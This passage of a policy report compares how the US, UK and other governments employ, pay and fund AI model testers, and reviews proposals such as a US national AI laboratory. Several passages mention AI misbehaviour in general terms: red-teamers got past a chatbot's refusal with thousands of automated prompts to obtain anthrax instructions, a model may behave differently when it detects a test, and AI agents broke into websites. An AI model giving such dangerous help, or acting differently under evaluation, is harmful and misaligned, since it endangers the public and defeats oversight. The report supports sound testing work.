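These officials would stay for only one or two years. When they return, they could help ministries learn about AI, which is one aim of the plan. But the institute would have to replace them constantly, and most of them would do administration or write guidelines instead of testing models. The institute is trying to hire researchers separately for the technical work.

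A committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party has proposed letting the institute pay specialists more than civil servants earn, on flexible annual salaries. IPA's staff are already outside the civil service, but this has evidently not been enough to let the institute pay what it thinks AI specialists cost. The committee also wants regular operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry, since a supplementary budget can pay for computers but is a risky basis for permanent jobs. The law would have to change for the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for the institute.

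The institute signed an agreement with Anthropic, the American AI company, in October 2025 to share information on evaluation methods, develop tools and benchmarks, and discuss future technology. The institute will need more technical staff of its own to learn much from the agreement.

### Pay, job security and the constraints that remain

The three countries offer young scientists quite different combinations of pay and security:

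| Employer | Example of early-career pay | Security | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNRS | At least about €43,000 a year in 2025 | Permanent after one year | Annual vote, with possible cuts during the year |
| Large German research organisations | About €59,000 a year from May 2026, before the annual bonus | Permanent for about 19% in the starting pay group | Basic grants to rise by 3% a year until at least 2030 |
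| RIKEN | ¥5.8 million a year for a competitive postdoctoral post | Temporary for most researchers | Annual vote, with goals for several years |

The French figure is twice the national minimum wage, the level the government has promised new permanent researchers since 2021. The German one is the first step of the federal scale for staff with a master's degree. RIKEN's salary, based on ¥487,000 a month, was worth about €35,000 at 2025 exchange rates. Taxes and living costs differ, so these figures cannot show who is best off. But a new CNRS researcher usually has several years of experience after a doctorate and still earns less than a beginner on the full German scale. French scientists seem to accept lower salaries in exchange for job security, while RIKEN's postdocs have neither high pay nor a permanent job.

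Some German researchers earn much less than the table suggests. Keller reports that doctoral researchers often work full-time for 65% of the pay scale, which would now be about €3,200 a month instead of €4,900. The law forbids these organisations to use public money to pay a scientist more than the federal rate, but it does not stop them from paying less.

An establishment like CNRS is outside a ministry's daily control but keeps civil-service pay and competitive entry. The CEA has neither of those, but the state still controls its total wage bill. PTB is subject to almost all the ordinary constraints, though its form gives a ministry the quickest access to its scientists. The German societies are free of most ministerial direction and of a federal agency's hiring procedures, but they can pay above federal rates only with private or EU money. Japan's agencies can hire outside the civil service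 and spend their grants flexibly, while ministers still control their goals and presidents.

The CEA's form is probably the most useful of these for a new AI body that needs specialists quickly. It allows permanent hiring without a national competition, and it lets managers pay a scarce specialist more without first finding a private sponsor. The new body would still need a wage budget large enough to cover such salaries. INESIA and Japan's institute avoided the delay of founding a new establishment, but each depends on the posts and pay rules of the organisations that lend it staff.

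## Who tests AI for governments now, and on what terms they are employed

The United States and Britain employ their own AI testers, while the French and Japanese institutes rely heavily on people from other organisations. The American testers work for a small centre in the Commerce Department, and the British testers work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry. Both study *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of the US Department of Energy's contractor-run laboratories also test AI models, although the department's largest AI projects use AI for science.

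The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a typical test. Four AISI experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them detailed instructions. The institute shares such results with the company that made the chatbot, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. This work needs people who can tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is correct and people who know how to attack a model, and AI companies compete hardest for the second group.

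### The American centre

The Commerce Department's centre, part of NIST, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and recruited several of its first leaders from outside government. They included Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, as head of AI safety, and academics from Stanford and the University of Southern California (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). In June 2025 the department renamed it CAISI and gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign AI. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

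*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It has signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and also works with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and let specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

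The centre has little money for this much work. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts its operating budget at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a government technology fund spread over two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says the centre has earned strong credibility with industry and government, but calls its funding precarious and cites reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling".

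The Institute for Progress assumes an average salary of $195,200 and a total cost of about $350,000 per person, including overheads. At that rate, the centre's $15 million budget would pay for roughly 43 people if it bought nothing else, or about 36 after the shares the think tank allows for computing and outside contracts. The centre could employ more people if it paid most of them less, and any staff on loan from other agencies would be extra.

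The centre can hire under NIST's pay bands, but these stop at the General Schedule cap of $197,200. The Institute for Progress suggests paying senior researchers more through NIST's senior scientific and professional posts or through *excepted service* appointments, which are outside the ordinary competitive hiring rules. The centre can also borrow specialists from universities and non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or from agencies that keep paying their salaries. Borrowing people is quick, but the institute regards it as a stopgap that could not staff even a minimal version of the centre.

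### Leadership and publication in 2026

In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns as director of the centre and removed him within days. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon.

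Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director while continuing to run NIST.

The centre also stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed. Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). In October CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary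 had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also argued that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Supporters of the new arrangement think access to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the change was needed.

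The order of events fits the critics' reading but does not prove that the White House ordered the halt to publication. White House involvement apparently began in about April, and Congress noticed the halt in August. But the centre had also lost two directors by then, and much of the account comes from anonymous officials. A better test of the centre's independence would be whether it publishes a finding that an American company or the White House dislikes.

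Burns's removal also shows how hard it can be to recruit AI experts into government. Most people with recent experience of building frontier models got it at a handful of companies. If the government rejects candidates for having worked at one of them, it has far fewer people to choose from. It could use narrower safeguards, such as requiring recruits to sell shares or stay out of evaluations of a former employer.

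### The bill to make the centre permanent

Congress has not yet passed a law establishing the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do so. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

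Obernolte himself called that amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the question to hold up the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap could matter as much as the money, since extra funds would not help much if the centre could not hire the specialists it wanted.

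| Yearly funding for the US centre | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, minimal centre | $26 million |
| Administration's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress, centre able to do all its assigned tasks | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

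The bill would authorise less than the administration had requested for 2027, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The higher estimates are also uncertain. The Institute for Progress based them on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies, including AISI, so it partly assumed that the American centre should look like the British one.

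Congress may approach the question differently after Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a wider AI bill she had written with Obernolte, and might proceed without him. In June the two had been drafting a framework that would both put the centre into law and override many state AI laws. The centre had cross-party support in committee, but its future could still depend on a dispute over other parts of such a bill.

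### How Britain pays its testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is not a separate legal entity. The government launched it in November 2023, building on an earlier taskforce. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and announced partnerships with bodies including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, according to the department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

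The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times puts its total staff at roughly 100, perhaps because it did not count the policy and operations teams. The government announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that money is spread evenly over four years, it would raise the yearly budget to £96 million.

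The institute pays its technical staff through an unusual combination of a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". An advertisement from April 2025, Jobijoba's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, gives the full scale:

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280 to £39,280 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505 to £52,505 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
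| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195 to £59,195 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230 to £66,230 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance roughly doubles most salaries. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the allowance accounts for the whole difference in pay between them. According to the advertisement, the job falls outside the government's usual pay framework for digital, data and technology staff because it requires deep expertise in frontier AI. The institute still recruits under the Civil Service Commission's rules.

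A specialist at level 6 can therefore earn more than a deputy director's maximum of £117,800 without managing a large team. Even the top salary is below £174,000, the threshold at which pay normally needs a Treasury minister's consent.

The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to the pension but nothing on the allowance, so someone at level 7 would get about £19,900, only 13.7% of their total pay. An April 2026 advertisement on Jobsgopublic gave the same pay figures for levels 4 to 6 as the one from a year earlier, so the pay scale does not seem to have kept up with inflation.

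The New York Times converts the £145,000 maximum to about $195,000, almost exactly the cap on General Schedule pay in the United States. Britain's advantage is therefore that it has a pay scale designed for AI specialists and enough money to employ many people on it, rather than a higher maximum.

### Who joins the institute, and who leaves

Many of the staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities or the intelligence services, often for much less than they could earn in industry. Some had turned down multimillion-dollar packages and called their time at the institute a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

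The institute can recruit people like Davies because it accepts almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsors visas. Applicants usually take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. Some jobs need security clearance, which normally requires at least two years' residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. A foreign specialist may therefore start unclassified work soon but wait years for access to the most secret material. American weapons laboratories are stricter because their clearance requires US citizenship.

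Britain also handled a link with Anthropic differently. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and chairs it, had been an early investor in the company. He sold his shares after joining and kept the job. His case differs slightly from that of Burns, a former employee, but it shows that a government can reduce a conflict of interest without losing the expert.

Tours of duty are temporary, and several of the AI Security Institute's leaders changed in 2026. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute and Security* (2026). Geoffrey Irving was still listed as chief scientist in June, but by November the institute called him a former chief scientist. Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had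 also replaced Adam Beaumont, the interim director.

These departures do not show how quickly other staff leave. Someone who returns to a company after two years may help the institute by keeping the two in contact. But frequent departures make it harder to pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly designed.

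### What companies let the institute see

AISI has no regulatory power and depends on voluntary agreements with companies. These have sometimes given it very good access. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model.

Access became less certain a few months later. In a letter published in September, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its next version, Mythos 5.1. News reports the same month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including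 Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name all the models. He also acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Accounts also differ on how much the institute learns about the way companies build their models. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train leading models. Both could be true if companies explain some of their safety methods but keep the training process secret. In that case the institute could become very good at finding faults in finished models and still know little about what caused them.

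In November 2026 a House of Commons committee said AISI's dependence on voluntary cooperation was a weakness. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's proposal for a law that would give the state powers to access models and create a separate regulator. The regulator could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block releases, while AISI would supply technical evidence. This division would let AISI keep working with companies as a research partner, but they might voluntarily share less with it if a regulator could use its findings against them.

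The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, but ministers can choose to publicise its views. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked it to publish a letter that briefed him on growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. This is weak evidence of independence, because Burnham agreed with the warning and was already calling for international rules. A minister who disagreed with a future warning could leave it unpublished, and no law protects the institute from reorganisation or closure.

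### AI at the energy laboratories

The US energy laboratories have secure sites and scientists who understand the weapons that an AI model might help someone build. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes *adversarial testing* for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyberattacks on the power grid. In this testing, experts try to make a model fail or give dangerous help.

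Testing AI models for nuclear risks is especially hard to do elsewhere. Only someone with access to secret designs can tell whether a model's answer is right, and a good test question may reveal a secret. Since 2024 NNSA has worked with Anthropic to test the company's models for these risks in a classified setting. Together with the national laboratories, they later built a classifier, a program that tries to separate dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones.

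FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that Lawrence Livermore developed its Mjölnir testbed with the Department of Energy's energy security office for utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors, laboratories and research organisations. Users upload a model, attack it, and measure how easily someone could manipulate it or make it leak information. A utility could use the results to choose the more robust of two models for its control room. The testbed can make AI safer to use, but it is not mainly designed to find out whether a frontier model could help a terrorist. A company may also be unwilling to upload its most valuable unreleased model.

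The department's *Genesis Mission* is much larger and mostly concerns the use of AI for science. It combines the laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI systems to speed up discoveries. As part of it, Argonne National Laboratory wants to build a centre with 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months, and that the chip company Nvidia has agreed to be an anchor partner. In July 2026 Argonne was still asking companies and universities how they might help build and use the centre.

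Having computers and staff for science does not automatically give the department the capacity to test AI. A chemist who uses AI to find a better battery material learns how to run large models, but she does not need to know how to break a chatbot's safeguards or detect that it is behaving differently during a test. The computers could also be used for testing if the department reserved time for it. Private investors would presumably want time on the computers too, so their agreement with the department could determine how much is available for the government's own work.

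### The three compared

The American centre, AISI and the energy laboratories have quite different strengths:

| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AISI | US energy laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | NIST's bands end at $197,200, with more possible in some senior scientific posts | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000) for specialists below the senior leadership | Set by the operator from market surveys, with up to $671,000 reimbursable in 2025 |
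| Secure facilities | Can test in classified settings with other agencies | Works with the intelligence agencies, and some staff have clearance | Weapons laboratories have their own classified sites and many cleared staff |
| Computing | Limited by a very small budget | Priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing | Some of the largest public supercomputers, with more planned |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements, often including versions with fewer safeguards | Voluntary agreements, with doubts in 2026 over access to some American models | Depends on particular projects and partners |
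| Independence | Staff asked to report informally to the White House | Part of a ministry, with no law of its own | Staff work for an operator, but the department controls most of the money |

The laboratories' higher pay limit gives them little advantage, because they base salaries on market surveys, which puts most of their scientists well below it. AISI has a lower maximum and has still recruited from the leading companies, which suggests that interesting work, good access to models and quick hiring can make up for part of the difference in pay. But these recruits don't show how many other people refused the pay cut.

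Computing is a clearer difference. Even with the full $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends, the American centre would spend only about $6 million on computing. It could do more by using the laboratories' machines. They can already cooperate through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose founding members in 2024 included the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories. The centre could obtain an unreleased model through its agreements, and laboratory scientists with security clearances could judge the model's answers. Someone would still have to design the tests and negotiate with the company, and the centre has had few people and no permanent director to organise that work.

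## Proposals for a dedicated AI laboratory

The US government has no laboratory devoted to frontier AI. Since 2025 a Washington policy organisation and two senators have made four main proposals to create one or to give the work to an existing body. The proposals differ mostly over who would employ the researchers and whether AI companies would have to cooperate.

| Proposal | Who would employ the researchers | Yearly cost | Legal route | Access to models |
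|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory, small version | An operator under contract to the Commerce Department | A few tens of millions of dollars | FFRDC rules, plus money from Congress | Voluntary |
| National AI Laboratory, full version | The same | Perhaps $130 million | The same | Voluntary |
| CAISI+ | The Commerce Department | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up | Money and new powers from Congress | Voluntary at first |
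| Existing FFRDCs as assessors | Their present operators | Extra work under existing contracts | Designation by the Defense Department | Voluntary |
| Hawley-Blumenthal programme | The Department of Energy, possibly with its laboratories | No sum in the bill | Act of Congress | Compulsory |

### What the three think-tank proposals would do

The first proposal comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The Commerce Department would sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory (NAIL), to develop better ways of measuring what AI models can do. The laboratory would also look for security weaknesses, help write international standards, and advise on which models or chips need export controls. It would mostly test models that companies had already trained, because training one on an industrial scale can cost tens or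 hundreds of millions of dollars.

The federation suggests that Commerce could start with a prototype staffed by a few dozen people. As a guide to the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

CAISI+, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, would instead enlarge the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Its director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, able to send warnings directly to the National Security Council and call emergency meetings of senior officials.

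The plan also includes a small, very secure computing facility, cut off from outside networks, which the centre would need to hold companies' model *weights* safely. Weights are the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Some tests require them, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The federation thinks 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, but it wants the building to withstand attacks by foreign governments. A summary of the plan by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adds an exemption from freedom-of-information requests for companies' sensitive data.

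The third proposal responds to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order asks companies to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". A classified test of cyber abilities determines which models qualify. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

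The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this because nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department designate existing federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. The candidates include Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by two non-profit companies, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the department.

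### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and its critics

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing compulsory. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to hand over whatever the energy secretary requested, including code, training data and weights. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

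Within 360 days the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. It would have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, opposes the bill as a drag on American companies. It quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill does not let the department reject a model that does badly in its tests. But officials could still delay a release, because the bill sets no limit on how long the department can keep asking for information, and a company could not release the model while a request was outstanding.

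*Review* (2025), from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on industrial security rules, makes a similar criticism. It regards the duty to provide information, backed by a fine, as effectively regulation, and notes that the bill provides no new funding. The department would have three months to build a classified testing programme from its existing budget.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worries about human extinction from AI, reviewed the bill favourably in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). The review's main criticism is that developers would not have to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. The bill is less clear on this than the review suggests. It counts a company as a developer once the company takes steps to start a training run, but it defines an advanced model as one that "was trained" above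 the threshold. A court might have to decide whether the department could demand information about a model still in training.

The threshold could also become outdated if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. The secretary could then propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill in September 2026, after AI agents broke into public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and that Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

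### Narrower bills and a British idea

Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower programme in the House. Their ATOMIC Act would have the energy laboratories test models for nuclear risks only, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. It would cover companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years and require them to give the testers secure access. This threshold would stay useful longer than one based on computing, though it would miss a small company that built a powerful model cheaply.

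Two other bills would strengthen the Commerce centre but leave its staff in the civil service. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft that would authorise $100 million a year for the centre in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill that would give the government more freedom to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows.

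In June 2023, Tony Blair and William Hague proposed a British national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test safe AI. The government put its AI testers in a ministry instead. A House of Commons committee that reported in November 2026 mainly wanted stronger legal powers over companies.

### Whether NAIL meets the FFRDC rules

Commerce could create NAIL without a new law, but it would first have to show that existing sources could not meet the need as effectively. The Federation of American Scientists argues that no current centre focuses on Commerce's work. The Software Engineering Institute serves defence, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mostly use AI to speed up science, and Commerce's only FFRDC, run by MITRE, specialises in cybersecurity.

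This is a fair description of their missions, but those missions can be interpreted broadly. The Software Engineering Institute could test models for Commerce if the Defense Department agreed and the work fitted the institute's purpose. The federation's own proposal for Executive Order 14409 relies on existing centres having the skills to judge frontier models, at least in cybersecurity. The case for a new Commerce laboratory is therefore much stronger in general measurement and standards than in cyber testing.

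Officials would also have to explain why they could not simply enlarge CAISI. Under the rules as rewritten in 2025, the comparison covers all government resources, and CAISI+ would do much of the same work as CAISI. The federation argues that CAISI recruits slowly and cannot match industry pay. That argument depends on how many specialists have refused jobs there because of pay or delays, which Commerce would need to find out before publishing its case.

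The second hurdle is that the government must have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The federation assigns this task to CAISSI, which has people who know how to test models but is small and has had little stable leadership in 2026. If NAIL spent $130 million a year, its budget would be almost nine times the centre's, which is roughly $15 million.

NAIL could make this worse by hiring CAISSI's staff. A tester at the $197,200 federal pay cap could move to the new laboratory for a large raise and work on the same models. David Bell described this problem in 1962, when contractors were drawing scientists away from the government's own laboratories. Commerce would need to expand CAISSI before or alongside NAIL, so the proposal would cost more than the laboratory's own budget.

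The rules also require reasonably continuous funding, which the federation concedes may depend on the congressional committees that control spending. Commerce cannot promise such funding, given how little Congress has appropriated for CAISSI. An operator would take a risk by hiring permanent researchers with only one year of funding.

Finding an operator free of conflicts of interest should be possible. Universities and non-profits already test AI models, although many universities take research money from AI companies. A candidate might have to give up some of that money or put the laboratory in a separate organisation. The operator must also disclose the laboratory's affairs to Commerce, which could worry companies that had given the laboratory secrets about unreleased models.

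The remaining requirements are easier. Commerce would have to separate NAIL's mission from that of its cybersecurity centre, control costs, get the commerce secretary's approval and publish a notice at least 90 days in advance. The federation describes the older procedure, with three notices over 90 days. Under either procedure, companies that sell AI testing could use the comment period to argue that they can already do the work.

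### Pay

According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. At the 2026 cap, that is $394,400 a year for new PhDs and at least $986,000 for senior researchers.

Old tax records support the claim about senior researchers. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2016 and had to report its highest salaries. That year it paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, about $1.9 million, or about 12 times the federal cap of $160,300. Ian Goodfellow, who joined in March, received more than $800,000, about five times the cap. They were two of the best-known people in the field, so their pay is weak evidence of what a typical senior researcher earned. But competition for such people has increased since then, and some staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have turned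 down packages worth millions of dollars.

The claim about new PhDs is harder to check because much of their pay is in shares of private companies, whose value is uncertain until the employee can sell them. A package that a company values at $400,000 may end up worth far more or less.

The government will reimburse a contractor up to $671,000 for one person's pay under the 2025 ceiling, so an FFRDC could match the lower figure of $394,400. The ceiling is only 68% of the higher figure, $986,000, and the operator would have to find the remaining $315,000 for each senior researcher or ask the agency for an exception. For 20 such researchers, the gap would be $6.3 million a year, or 4.8% of a $130 million budget, which is a larger share than the maximum fee at Los Alamos under its profit-making operator.

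NAIL would not always need to match industry pay. The federation argues that many senior researchers dislike having a company set their agenda, and that some have moved to universities for much less money so that they can choose their subjects and publish. AISI's recruits are better evidence, since they took pay cuts to join a government body. But scientists who tested companies' unreleased models could not publish everything they found, so NAIL would have to give them enough open research to compensate.

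### What the money would buy

The Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per person includes about $155,000 in benefits, buildings and other overheads. If these overheads stay the same for better-paid staff, a new PhD at industry pay would cost about $550,000 a year and a senior researcher about $1.14 million.

Computing is the other large cost. The Institute for Progress allows 8% of staff costs for it, which would give a $10 million laboratory less than $1 million. The federation expects even model testing to need "millions of dollars a year" in computing, so the following table sets aside 20% of each budget. The remaining 80% goes on people:

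| Yearly budget | For computing | Staff at $350,000 each | Staff at $550,000 each | Staff at $1.14 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million | 22 | 14 | 7 |
| $30 million | $6 million | 68 | 43 | 21 |
| $130 million | $26 million | 297 | 189 | 91 |

At $10 million, a laboratory that paid industry salaries would be too small to test several companies' models in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity at once. With $30 million, it could employ perhaps three senior researchers and ten new PhDs at industry pay, and 43 others at the federal rate. That total of 56 people fits the federation's description of the prototype. With $130 million, a similar mix might be 20 senior researchers, 60 new PhDs and 137 others, or 217 people.

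The full version would therefore have to be much smaller than the Software Engineering Institute. That institute has 700 staff and a budget of $130 million, or about $186,000 per person to cover all its costs, which is less than the federal salary cap. With $130 million, Commerce could not both match the institute's size and pay AI researchers competitive salaries.

CAISI+ seems more expensive per researcher than NAIL. If the low estimate of 80 technical staff goes with the low budget of $67 million, it would spend about $840,000 a year per person. At the high end, with 150 people and $155 million, it would spend just over $1 million per person. CAISI+ probably costs more because of its secure computing, emergency work and support staff. A version of NAIL that held companies' weights would need similar protection, and the $130 million comparison does not include that cost.

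### Seventeen months

Commerce published the first notice for its cybersecurity FFRDC on 22 April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE on 24 September 2014, about 17 months later. The federation says it usually takes 12 to 18 months to go from notice to full operation. NAIL's staff would then need security clearance for some of the work, which can add six months or more.

AI companies release several models in that time. If Commerce had published a notice when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it might have signed a contract in October 2026. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, and testers were already concerned about access to its successor. The most urgent problem had also changed. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon. The Institute for Progress associates Mythos with a large jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks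 without human help.

Supporters can reply that a laboratory is meant to last for decades, so a 17-month wait is a poor reason not to start one. The Institute for Progress also expects a good set of tests to last many years without major changes, so once the staff had built it, they would be able to keep up with new models. This seems optimistic for general-purpose AI. If every new model passes a test, the test no longer helps officials decide which model is more dangerous, and the staff have to write a harder one.

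Starting with the prototype would save less time than its size suggests. Recruiting 50 people instead of 200 might take a few months less, but Commerce would still have to observe the notice period and choose an operator. The quickest option is to give the existing FFRDCs more work, because their contracts are already in place. The 90-day Hawley-Blumenthal deadline looks shorter, but it would not start until Congress had passed the bill.

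CAISI+ has fallen behind its schedule. The Federation of American Scientists wanted it to reach full capacity by early 2027 and warned that work on the secure facility had to begin at once. Congress has not provided the money, and the federation estimated that construction would start only after a year of preparation.

### Knowledge that companies hold

Los Alamos became expert in nuclear weapons because the government gave it the job of designing them. The government also owned the designs and test results, and for a long time no private company could compete for its scientists. A new AI laboratory would start without these advantages, because private companies train the most capable models and competition makes them keep much of what they learn secret.

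Weapons designers developed their judgement by predicting test results and seeing where they were wrong. An AI researcher gets similar practice by helping to train a large model and finding out why it behaves unexpectedly. NAIL could train small models, but some abilities appear only in large ones, so its staff would gradually fall behind their former colleagues at AI companies unless the laboratory kept hiring from those companies or got regular access to their work.

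A laboratory can test something well without building it. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI testing with the government's car crash tests. Crash testers do not need to know how to run a car factory. The comparison supports NAIL's measurement work, though the government can buy a car from a dealer but can get an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A model can also behave differently when it detects a test, which a car normally cannot do.

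The laboratory model fits nuclear risks best. Scientists at the weapons laboratories have the secret knowledge needed to judge an AI model's answers, which no AI company could acquire alone. The ATOMIC Act would use this knowledge without requiring a new institution. The case is less clear for biology because much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers and universities, though government laboratories have secure facilities and classified information about past weapons programmes.

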